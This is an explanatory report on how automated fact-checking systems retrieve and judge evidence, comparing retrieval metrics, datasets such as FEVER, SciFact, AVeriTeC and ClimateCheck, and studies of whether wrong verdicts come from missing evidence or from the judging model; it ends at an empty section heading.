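# Measuring evidence quality in automated fact-checking

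## How an automated fact-checker finds and uses evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to retrieve evidence and decide from it whether a statement is true. Researchers proposed it as an aid to journalists, who cannot check claims by hand as fast as people spread them. Early work divided the job into identifying a claim, retrieving evidence and producing a verdict, and these three steps still organise the field (*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, 2026). Evidence quality matters in the last two steps, because a system has to find the right text and then draw the right conclusion from it. A failure at either step can produce the same wrong verdict.

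### One claim from store to verdict

In an invented example, the claim "The Dunmere Bridge opened before the Callow Tunnel" is false because the bridge opened in 1934 and the tunnel in 1929. No single passage gives both dates, so a fact-checker has to find two passages and compare them.

The system searches a store, which is the collection of documents or passages available for that claim. A store may be the whole of Wikipedia, a set of research abstracts or a batch of saved web pages. The simplest search query is the claim itself, but many systems first break the claim up. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model splits a complex claim into sub-claims. Other systems write questions, such as "When did the Callow Tunnel open?". Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Automated Verification of Textual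 Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that many top-scoring teams in their competition thought such questions essential for good retrieval.

Everything the search returns forms the candidate pool. Suppose that it holds five passages here, which different methods rank differently:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score (rank) | Rank after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The Dunmere Bridge opened in May 1934." | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 (1) | 1 |
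| B. "The Callow crossing, bored under the river, took its first cars in 1929." | 5 | 3 | 0.0313 (4) | 2 |
| C. "Painters gave the Dunmere Bridge its green coat in 1971." | 3 | 4 | 0.0315 (3) | 4 |
| D. "The Callow Tunnel museum opened in 2003." | 2 | 2 | 0.0323 (2) | 3 |
| E. "Drivers pay no toll in the Callow Tunnel." | 4 | 5 | 0.0310 (5) | 5 |

Keyword retrieval, also called sparse retrieval, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, sums a score for each shared word. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose some of their score. Passage B ranks last because the only distinctive word it shares with the claim is "Callow".

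Embedding retrieval, or dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system returns the passages nearest to the query. According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), keyword search is good at matching exact terms such as drug names and gene identifiers, while embeddings can handle paraphrase and synonyms. Passage B rises to third because "took its first cars" means roughly the same as "opened".

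Hybrid retrieval merges the two lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across both lists; *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) gives the formula. Passage B receives 1/65 + 1/63, or 0.0313. Another method rescales both sets of scores and takes a weighted average, as in *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a study of when hybrid retrieval does harm. Merging can do harm even in this small example, where passage B falls from third in the embedding list to fourth in the merged list because of its poor keyword rank.

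Reranking scores the pool of candidate passages again, using more computation per passage. It usually relies on a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one passage together and outputs a relevance score, as *RAGSmith* (2025) explains. Running it on every passage in a large store would take too long, but a few dozen candidates are manageable. In this example, reranking moves passage B up to second place. The cross-encoder still scores each passage separately, so reranking doesn't check whether the top passages together settle the claim.

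Selection cuts the pool down to the packet, the passages that the judge will read. If the limit is three, the reranked packet holds A, B and D. Real limits vary a good deal. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40 candidates per search and eight passages per packet. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) provided a baseline system for a competition on climate claims. That system takes 1,500 abstracts from BM25, reorders them by embedding similarity, passes the best 150 to a cross-encoder and keeps five.

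The judge is the model that reads the claim and the packet and gives a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough information or, in some datasets, conflicting evidence. It may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model given a prompt. For the bridge claim, it has to detect that 1934 comes after 1929 and disregard the museum. Some systems then check the verdict. The program that Pavlíček and colleagues tested changes "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" if the judge has not marked any passage as clearly supporting that verdict.

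### Measuring retrieval and verdicts

To score retrieval, researchers need to know what the system should have found. Human annotators therefore record reference evidence, often called gold evidence, for each claim. For the bridge claim, the gold evidence is passages A and B.

Precision is the share of returned passages that belong to the reference evidence, and recall is the share of the reference evidence that the system returned. The packet of A, B and D has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which here is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67, or 0.8. F1 is low if either number is low, so a system cannot get a high F1 by returning everything in the store.

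Recall@K is recall counted over the first K results. In the fused list, before reranking, the first three passages are A, D and C, so Recall@3 is 1/2, while Recall@5 is 2/2. The search found both pieces of evidence, but a packet of only the first three passages would leave out the tunnel's date. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, prefer Recall@K to measures that count only the first relevant result, because many claims need several documents. Even so, a recall of 1/2 can make a system look better than it is, because the bridge's date alone doesn't show which structure opened first.

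Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right verdict. It can only be 1 or 0 for the bridge claim alone, so suppose that claim is in a batch of ten, where six are refuted, three are supported and one lacks enough information. A judge that always answers "refuted" gets the bridge claim right and reaches an accuracy of 6/10 without reading anything. Macro-F1 penalizes this strategy more because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For "refuted", precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/6, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The other two labels score zero, so macro-F1 is 0.75/3, or 0.25. Usmanova and colleagues note that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when labels are unbalanced.

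### What verdict accuracy leaves out

Accuracy and macro-F1 measure only the verdict, not the evidence packet. Considering both gives four possible outcomes, depending on whether the verdict is correct and whether the evidence is adequate, meaning that the packet holds enough to settle the claim.

| | Evidence adequate | Evidence inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | Packet A, B, D. The judge compares 1934 with 1929 and answers "refuted". | Packet C, E. The judge has only paint and tolls to go on, and answers "refuted". |
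| **Verdict wrong** | Packet A, B, D. The judge has both dates, confuses their order and answers "supported". | Packet A, D, C. The judge mistakes the museum's 2003 for the tunnel's opening and answers "supported". |

Accuracy depends only on the row, but the two wrong verdicts need different repairs. A judge that confuses the order of two dates needs replacing or retraining, and more searching would not help. Where passage B is missing, better retrieval or selection could help, although the judge also misread the museum passage. A judge that read it correctly would have answered "not enough information", which is the sensible verdict on packet A, D, C. The scorer would still mark that answer wrong, because the claim is labelled "refuted".

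The problem with the correct verdict on paint and tolls is harder to spot, because the accuracy figure counts that verdict as a success. The judge may have learned the dates during training, or it may tend to choose the more common label. Either way, the user receives a correct answer with citations that do not support it, and has no reason to expect the next answer to be correct.

Real systems sometimes reach the right verdict with the wrong evidence, or the wrong verdict with the right evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tested an early system on claims checked against Wikipedia. The system gave the right label to 50.91% of them, but to only 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" label also had to come with correct evidence. The gap somewhat overstates how often the system was right without valid evidence, because the annotators had missed some valid evidence and the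 system got no credit for finding it.

Pavlíček and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which the system retrieved all the reference evidence but gave the wrong final verdict. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the annotated sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge found the claim refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A later check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

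### The datasets

Four datasets recur in research on these errors.

| Dataset | Claims | Store | Form of the evidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445, written from Wikipedia | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Sentences | Supported, refuted, not enough information |
| SciFact | 1,409, written from scientific papers | 5,183 research abstracts | Sentences within an abstract | The same three, for each claim and abstract |
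| AVeriTeC | 5,783, from fact-checking organisations | The web, or about 955 saved documents per claim | Questions and answers with web sources | The same three, plus conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
| ClimateCheck | 958, in the style of social media | 394,269 research abstracts | Whole abstracts | The same three, for each claim and abstract |

FEVER's claims are artificial. Thorne and colleagues had annotators write claims based on a Wikipedia sentence and then alter them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim and picked the sentences that justified the label. About 12% of claims draw on more than one page. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County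 and another that gives the county's rank. Annotators were told to be cautious, so a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since she could hold two citizenships.

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, described in *Fact or Fiction*, from sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators with scientific training rewrote these sentences as claims about a single finding, and an expert wrote negated versions to supply claims that the abstracts refute. Where an abstract supports or refutes a claim, annotators also marked a rationale, the smallest group of sentences that justifies the label. Each label describes how one abstract bears on one claim. The authors argue that a general verdict on a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

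*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 claims that journalists at 50 organisations had checked, and the 2024 competition brought the total to 5,783. Most are false, because fact-checkers tend to choose false or misleading claims. Annotators rebuilt each investigation as questions and answers backed by web pages. Another annotator then saw only the claim and those answers and gave their own verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and claims that still had conflicting verdicts were dropped. The fourth label covers cases like the claim that the United States had succeeded in cutting greenhouse emissions, where the recorded answers show a fall between 2007 and 2017 and then a rise of 3.4% in 2018.

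*The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) pairs informally worded claims with scientific abstracts. Some claims came from Twitter and Reddit, and a language model rewrote others, mostly from news articles, in the style of tweets. Graduate students in climate science labelled the pairs. The first edition had 435 claims, and the 2026 edition has 958 claims and 4,927 labelled pairs. Neither edition gives an overall verdict for each claim. The researchers used BM25 and a cross-encoder to choose which abstracts the students would read, so the reference evidence is skewed towards abstracts that those tools rank highly.

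### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about where errors arise. Usmanova and colleagues gave judges the reference evidence instead of what the system had retrieved, and concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Pavlíček and colleagues followed the reference evidence through the system and found that many errors occurred after it had reached the judge. Both accounts concern what happens to the evidence, but the verdict on paint and tolls shows that a judge may also answer from memory or from the wording of the claim, making little use of the packet.

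They also disagree about how to score evidence. Suppose the store contains one more passage: "The Callow Tunnel was five years old when the Dunmere Bridge opened." This passage settles the claim by itself, but a packet holding only that passage has a recall of zero because the annotators recorded A and B. The FEVER score, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) used in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, credits a decisive verdict only if the system also returns a complete annotated set, so it would give no credit here. The AVeriTeC score accepts evidence whose text is similar enough to the reference, so the result would depend on the passage's wording. A third approach checks whether the packet is enough to settle the claim, regardless of what the annotators recorded. The choice of approach also affects the first dispute, because it determines whether evidence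 counts as missing and therefore whether an error can be blamed on its absence.

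## The case that missing evidence causes most wrong verdicts

A judge that never receives the Callow Tunnel's opening date cannot compare it with the Dunmere Bridge's, however well it reasons. Missing evidence therefore limits the accuracy of any judge that decides only from the packet. As long as that limit is low, improving the search should prevent more errors than improving the judge.

Thorne and colleagues calculated the limit on accuracy for FEVER by assuming a perfect judge. It gives the right verdict when the search has returned a complete set of annotated evidence, and otherwise answers "not enough information". That answer is correct for a third of their test claims, so the highest possible accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × s, where s is the share of the other claims for which the search returned complete evidence. With five Wikipedia pages per claim, s was 55.30% and the limit was 70.20%.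 Cutting those pages down to five sentences reduced s to 44.22% and the limit to 62.81%. Even with 100 pages, 13% of the claims that needed evidence lacked a complete set.

Their real judge, a small neural network, scored 52.09% in the full system and 80.82% when it read the annotated sentences. There are two ways to divide up the errors. With a perfect judge, missing evidence lowers the score by 37 points, and replacing that judge with the real one lowers it by another 11. With perfect evidence, the real judge's mistakes lower the score by 19 points, and switching to retrieved evidence lowers it by another 29. Missing evidence has the larger effect either way. A modern language model would misread fewer sentences, but it might also know some answers already, and the limit does not apply to a judge that answers from memory.

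### Replacing retrieved evidence with reference evidence

The comparison between 52.09% and 80.82% is an early example of gold-evidence substitution. Researchers run the whole system on labelled claims and record its accuracy. They then replace each packet with the reference evidence and rerun the same judge with the same prompt and settings. For the bridge claim, passages A and B would replace A, D and C. The difference between the two accuracies is the gain from better evidence. A claim labelled "not enough information" has no reference evidence, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Thorne and colleagues used a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page.

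Suppose a judge gets 50 of 100 claims right with retrieved evidence and 68 right with annotated reference passages. The 18-point gain is a net figure, because the new evidence may have corrected 22 verdicts and made four correct ones wrong. The judge still gets 32 claims wrong with the reference passages.

Usmanova and colleagues ran this test on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. They used AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER, a dataset that pairs real-world climate claims with sentences from Wikipedia. They retrieved evidence with TF-IDF, a keyword method that is simpler than BM25 but, like BM25, gives rare words more weight. Reference evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison in which both models used evidence from BM25.

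| Dataset | Gain from reference evidence, 8B judge | Gain from reference evidence, 70B judge | Gain from replacing the 8B judge with the 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 16 | 14 | 18.2 |
| SciFact | 19 | 18 | 1.0 |
| ClimateCheck | 14 | 15 | 6.3 |
| ClimateFEVER | 20 | 22 | 1.3 |

On three of the four datasets, reference evidence helped much more than a larger judge did. On AVeriTeC, the larger judge added 18.2 points, slightly more than reference evidence added for the smaller judge. The comparison also favours retrieval, because it tests perfect evidence against a single step up in model size. No real search will return exactly what the annotators chose, but judges much stronger than Llama 3.1 already exist.

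The gains are also too small to show that missing evidence causes *most* wrong verdicts. Usmanova and colleagues do not report the accuracies behind the gains, but their BM25 results provide a rough baseline. With BM25 evidence, the smaller model got 54% of SciFact claims wrong, so a gain of 19 points would remove about a third of its errors. On ClimateCheck it got 72% wrong, so a gain of 14 points would remove about a fifth. The largest estimated reduction is just under half, for the larger model on AVeriTeC. On these figures, more than half of the errors would remain after perfect retrieval, though retrieval may still be the best single thing to improve.

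Usmanova and colleagues found that a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also performed better with reference evidence than with retrieved evidence. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports the same pattern for biomedical claims.

### Why searches miss the evidence

The next table shows how much there was to gain. It gives the recall that Usmanova and colleagues measured for TF-IDF, SANCTUARY (the runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition) and AIC CTU (the winner). The last column shows how many words the claims share with their reference evidence.

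| Dataset | TF-IDF, Recall@5 | TF-IDF, Recall@20 | SANCTUARY, Recall@5 | AIC CTU, Recall@5 | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.093 |
| SciFact | 0.217 | 0.805 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.087 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.080 | 0.207 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.047 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.138 | 0.343 | 0.193 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

TF-IDF found only about an eighth of the reference evidence on AVeriTeC. This row is not directly comparable with the others because it counts any text that is similar enough to the annotators' answers. The figure is the same for 20 results as for five. Usmanova and colleagues explain that a typical AVeriTeC claim has only one relevant document, so a longer list adds nothing once the search has found it. But this does not explain why the extra 15 results included none of the evidence that the first five had missed, which was most of it.

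On SciFact, TF-IDF returned 80% of the reference evidence in its first 20 results but only 22% in its first five. A packet of only those five would omit most of the evidence the search had found, so better reranking would help here even without a better search. But higher recall does not guarantee better verdicts. AIC CTU recovered more of the SciFact evidence than SANCTUARY but was less accurate, at 56.6% against 70.2%.

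One reason for the misses is that claims and evidence use different words. The overlap in the table is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. The bridge claim shares four of ten words with passage A, or 0.4. With passage B, which describes the tunnel as a "crossing", it shares only "the" and "Callow" out of 17 words, or 0.12. The average for ClimateCheck is 0.047, or about one word in 21.

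Usmanova and colleagues describe a social media post that jokes about vanishing ice caps, ends in a hashtag, and shares no words with the abstract that supports it. The search returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature, and the judge's verdict was "not enough information". Scientific claims can have the same problem on a smaller scale, as when a claim uses "inhibits" where the abstract uses "suppresses".

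Evidence against a claim can be especially hard to find, because the claim often lacks the words that would lead to it. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but nothing in the claim suggests searching for "Hawaiian".

Word overlap only partly explains differences in recall. TF-IDF had higher recall on SciFact than on ClimateFEVER, even though SciFact claims share fewer words with their evidence. ClimateFEVER claims typically need two to five passages, which makes a complete set harder to find. Recall also depends on the size of the store, and ClimateCheck has about 76 times as many abstracts as SciFact.

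*MegaMem* (2026) isolates the effect of store size in a system that retrieves stored memories for a language model. As the store grew from 20 million to 250 million tokens (the word pieces that language models process), correctness with reference evidence changed by 0.30% in one version of the system and 2.33% in another. With retrieved evidence, it changed by 12.50% and 19.93%. In fact-checking, Pavlíček and colleagues likewise found that evidence was harder to recover and accuracy was lower in full stores than in stores selected using the annotations.

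ClimateCheck fits the retrieval argument poorly. TF-IDF recovered the least evidence there, so substitution should have helped the most, but the gains of 14 and 15 points were among the smallest. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the judges struggled to connect slang with formal abstracts even when they had the right abstract. If so, the difference in vocabulary causes errors in both retrieval and judging, and a better search would fix only some of them.

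### How one miss leads to a wrong verdict

The effect of a miss depends partly on what the judge reads instead. One common substitute is a page about another person with the same name. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested retrieval programs with questions and claims about people and things that share names. One example is the trombonist Abe Lincoln. When they asked which instrument he played, one program ranked the president's page first and the musician's page sixth. A judge that received only the president's page would have no support for the true claim that Abe Lincoln played the trombone, and might reject it.

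For claims about people, a small classifier reached 77.7% accuracy with the correct page and 59.8% with 20 retrieved pages. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would give about 50%. With the correct page, the classifier was more accurate on less famous people (80.3%) than on the most famous person with each name (73.6%). With retrieved pages, it was less accurate on the less famous people (57.7% against 60.1%). This suggests that evidence about less famous people was harder to find, since claims about them were not harder to judge. Accuracy fell less for things such as films and songs, by 5.7 points with a different retriever. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous names, so their results show how much confusing names can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary fact-checking.

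A search can also fail partway through a chain of linked facts. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the painter Peder Severin Krøyer favoured naturalism, as did the artist with whom Ossian Elgström studied. The claim doesn't name this teacher, so the search has to find a page that does before it can look for the teacher's views on naturalism. If it misses that page, it has no name to use in the second search.

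*HoVer* (2020) introduced a dataset of such claims, each needing two to four Wikipedia pages, and lengthened the chains by replacing names with descriptions. For supported claims, the first 100 TF-IDF results included every necessary page for 80.0% of two-page claims, 39.2% of three-page claims and 15.6% of four-page claims. If each page had the same, independent chance of being found, the two-page result would imply an 89% chance of finding each page and about a 64% chance of finding all four. The actual four-page figure is far lower, probably because the later pages share fewer words with the claim.

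A judge trained on complete evidence scored 81.2% on this dataset when given complete evidence but 67.6% when given retrieved evidence, only four points above a judge that saw the claim alone. Another version, apparently trained on retrieved evidence, scored 73.7%. Changing the judge's training thus recovered almost half of the loss without any improvement in the search.

More searching helps only up to a point. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) varied the number of successive retrieval steps and found that the best number matched the number of pages needed to check the claim, for claims that needed two, three or four pages. Fewer steps left the evidence incomplete, and more steps added text that made the verdicts worse.

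*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on question answering, using 50 questions that each required several facts. The models' accuracy was 22 to 44 points lower with ten retrieved passages than with every relevant article plus 20 irrelevant ones. With 200 retrieved passages, which included all the necessary facts for 90% of the questions, the gap disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shrank to four points for GPT-5.

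An incomplete packet can also appear to contradict a true claim. In one AVeriTeC case from Usmanova and colleagues, the claim was that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The supporting evidence was split across two documents. The search returned a report on another arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, and the judge's verdict was "refuted". SANCTUARY predicted "refuted" too often on this dataset, which the researchers attribute partly to fragmentary evidence like this and partly to the large number of refuted claims in the training data.

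In other cases, incomplete evidence leads to a more cautious error. Checking whether the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average required two Wikipedia passages. The search returned only one, and the judge answered "not enough information", which was reasonable given that evidence.

These examples come from a sample of only 40 errors, which two language models classified. Both models classified 38% of the cases as wrong or debatable labels rather than clear mistakes by the system. The sample is useful for showing how errors arise, but not how common each kind is.

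### Counting the errors by hand

Thorne and colleagues examined a much larger sample of 961 failures on FEVER. The search had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of them, while the judge had misclassified the claim despite suitable evidence in 13.84%. The 58.27% is not a share of wrong verdicts, because 28.51% of the sample consisted of correct labels that came without correct evidence. The ratio of roughly four to one between the two figures therefore doesn't show how much more often wrong verdicts come from retrieval than from the judge.

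Some of the evidence counted as missing had been found. In 21.85% of the cases, the system found evidence that the annotators had overlooked. In a separate check, the annotators had recorded 72.36% of the evidence found by experts with no time limit.

Shukla and colleagues seem to offer stronger support. In their system, one agent writes questions about the claim, another answers them from the evidence, and a third picks the verdict from the questions and answers. Three people reviewed 180 claims that the system had misclassified. Shukla and colleagues attribute 59.05% of errors to insufficient evidence, 23.81% to the answers, 14.29% to the questions and only 2.86% to the verdict step.

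These percentages fit 62, 25, 15 and 3 cases out of 105, but do not give whole numbers of cases out of 180. All three reviewers agreed on the label the system had given in 105 cases, so the breakdown apparently leaves out the other 75. The 62 cases are those left after the reviewers had assigned faults to the three agents, and a chart in the paper labels them "No Fault".

Shukla and colleagues gave the system the evidence that came with each dataset, and it did not search for more. The 62 cases are therefore claims that the supplied evidence could not settle, not cases where a retriever missed a passage. They show that evidence can be inadequate even when people have prepared it. The 2.86% understates errors in judging the evidence, because it covers only the agent that picks the verdict, and that agent never reads the evidence. Adding the errors of the answering agent, which does read it,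 brings the total to 28 of 105, or 27%.

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, studied a system that did search, using a copy of Wikipedia. They classified 250 errors by hand, and retrieval failures were the largest group. Most of these involved a page about the wrong entity, as with Abe Lincoln. The system was more confident in these errors than in any other kind, so users could not rely on low confidence as a warning. Dixit and Pandey selected errors across confidence levels, labels and datasets, so the shares in their sample may differ from the shares among all errors.

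In their substitution test, retrieval accounts for a smaller share of errors. Replacing the retrieved passages with the reference documents raised accuracy on FEVER from 84.71% to 86.80%, which removes only about one error in seven. On HoVer, where claims need several pages, accuracy rose from 61.42% to 73.25%, which removes nearly a third. Both results are tentative because they appear in an appendix where Dixit and Pandey note that several other tables contain placeholder values.

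## The case that most errors arise in judging the evidence

In the substitution tests by Usmanova and colleagues, more than half of the errors would have remained even with perfect retrieval, on a rough estimate from their figures. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often the judge gives a wrong verdict despite having the evidence. For each claim the system got wrong, they recorded which passages the judge had read.

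### Tracing the evidence to the verdict

The study used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims that people wrote to defeat fact-checking systems. The judge was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight language model. The basic procedure, called a single pass, runs one hybrid search with the claim as the query, reranks up to 40 candidates and gives the judge a packet of at most eight passages.

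A program then looked for the reference evidence in the store, the candidate pool and the packet. It counted the evidence as complete if it found every item in at least one of the sets the annotators had recorded. For the bridge claim, that means passages A and B. The search missed B if it is in the store but not the pool, and selection dropped B if it is in the pool but not the packet. If both passages are in the packet and the verdict is still wrong, the error occurred after retrieval and selection.

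Every claim went through this procedure twice, once with a small store of evidence and once with a full one. The small stores contained only evidence that the annotators had recorded: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and, for each AVeriTeC claim, its own one to ten annotated questions and answers. The full stores contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. A search that returns 40 passages from a store of 46 will miss almost nothing. Pavlíček and colleagues used the small stores for this reason, since any remaining errors must come from something other than the search.

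### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

With the small stores, the packet contained a complete set of reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system failed on 62 of the 228. In two of those cases, selection had dropped some of the evidence, and four were operational failures, such as a reply that the program could not read. In the other 56, the judge had a complete set of evidence and the final verdict was wrong.

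The figure of 56 out of 62 is the strongest result for the view that errors arise in judging the evidence, but it follows partly from the design, in which retrieval could hardly fail and nearly all errors had to come later. The error rate on claims with complete evidence is more informative. It was about a quarter overall, with 12% on FEVER, 24% on FEVER 2.0 and 33% on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC packets held answers that human annotators had written while reconstructing a fact-check, yet overall accuracy on that dataset was only 65%, slightly below the 66% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored.

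In 33 of the 56 cases, the system answered "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had found to be supported or refuted. Fifteen of these abstentions came from the judge. The other 18 came from validation rules, which a program applies after the judge has answered. There are four rules:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
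- A "supported" verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- Passages that point in opposite directions require the verdict "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires such passages.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". The table divides the 33 abstentions by cause.

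| Source of the abstention | What happened | FEVER and FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Did not treat a stated property as ruling out the claim | 5 | 0 |
| Judge | Did not resolve an unusual paraphrase | 2 | 0 |
| Judge | Did not treat a satirical or fabricated origin as a refutation | 0 | 4 |
| Judge | Did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 0 | 4 |
| Rules | The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 3 | 2 |
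| Rules | The verdict was right, but no passage carried a matching mark | 1 | 2 |
| Rules | The check on reported speech rejected the verdict | 0 | 8 |
| Rules | The judge declared a conflict without clear passages on both sides | 0 | 2 |

The division between judge and rules comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because the language model Claude proposed them and no human independently validated them.

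The Labor Day claim is one of five cases in which the verdict contradicted the reasoning. The first rule detected the mismatch but could only abstain, even though the reply already contained the right answer. A program that took the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have got all five claims right.

The check on reported speech was the most harmful. Of the ten verdicts it rejected across the 293 claims, seven had been correct. One claim said that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", and the program treated "states" as a verb of speaking. Another claim gave a date by which Milwaukee County had "declared" its first coronavirus case. The judge had refuted it using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the check rejected the verdict.

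The rules turned a correct verdict into an error in only ten of their 18 mistaken abstentions. In the other eight, including Labor Day, the judge's verdict was already wrong. Switching the rules off would therefore have left 46 of the 56 errors in place. It would also have lost five correct abstentions elsewhere, so the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts by a net five across all the claims. The loss was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

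Some of the judge's 15 abstentions are open to dispute. One FEVER claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the judge did not. A film can be both, just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian under FEVER's own guidelines. On AVeriTeC, the judge had evidence that certain stories came from satirical websites and answered that this did not show whether the events had happened. A journalist would call those stories false. The judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators, and specifying acceptable inferences in the prompt might prevent such errors without any change to the search or the model. The arithmetic failures are clearer mistakes. In one case, the judge had two counts but did not divide one by the other to check a percentage.

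### Whether other judges make the same errors

These errors also occurred with models larger than the original judge, whose 9 billion parameters are few by the standards of 2026. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten open-weight judges from eight model families, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. In their final verdicts, all ten abstained on some claims that the annotators had found to be supported or refuted. The original model did so least often, on 17 of 215 claims, and the highest count was 82. The 27- and 122-billion-parameter models from the original's family abstained on 37 and 28.

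Of the 476 abstentions across all ten judges, 391 came from the judges themselves and 85 from the rules. More than one model made the kind of mistake seen in the Labor Day case. In 27 cases, spread over eight judges, the verdict contradicted every passage that the judge had marked with confidence.

Nobody checked whether the packets in this comparison held enough evidence to judge the claims. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims, which could mean that the judges share a weakness or that the packets for those claims were insufficient. The packets came from annotated evidence, so most probably held what the annotators had recorded, but the researchers did not trace that evidence as they had in the main experiment.

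A companion study by the same group, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), partly fills this gap. It used packets for 300 AVeriTeC claims, each mixing the claim's annotated answers with answers written for other claims, so the reference evidence was always present. The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims and the 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family on 156. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. The sample deliberately included extra claims from the two hardest classes, "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", so these scores are not comparable with the 65% in the main study.

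Asking the small judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its number of correct answers from 186 to 196. A more elaborate procedure did about as well at a similar cost. Two model roles proposed findings with quotations, a third assessed each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it, and a program derived the verdict. Using this verdict when the procedure reached one, and the judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct answers. Both methods gained about three percentage points, but more than a third of the verdicts were still wrong even with the annotated evidence in the packet.

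Judges can be too decisive as well as too cautious. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied 150 AVeriTeC claims with recorded evidence on both sides, for which the right label is "conflicting evidence". Four judges, two of them proprietary, answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims, even though the prompt included a detailed description of the conflicting label, three examples of it and an instruction not to pick a side. More retrieval could not have prevented these errors because the judges already had evidence on both sides.

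One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side. It is unclear how many of the verdicts were mistakes, since many readers would accept "refuted" for the mask claim. The AVeriTeC paper does not report how well annotators agreed on the conflicting class in particular, and Xu started an independent check of those labels but did not complete it.

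### The same claims with full collections

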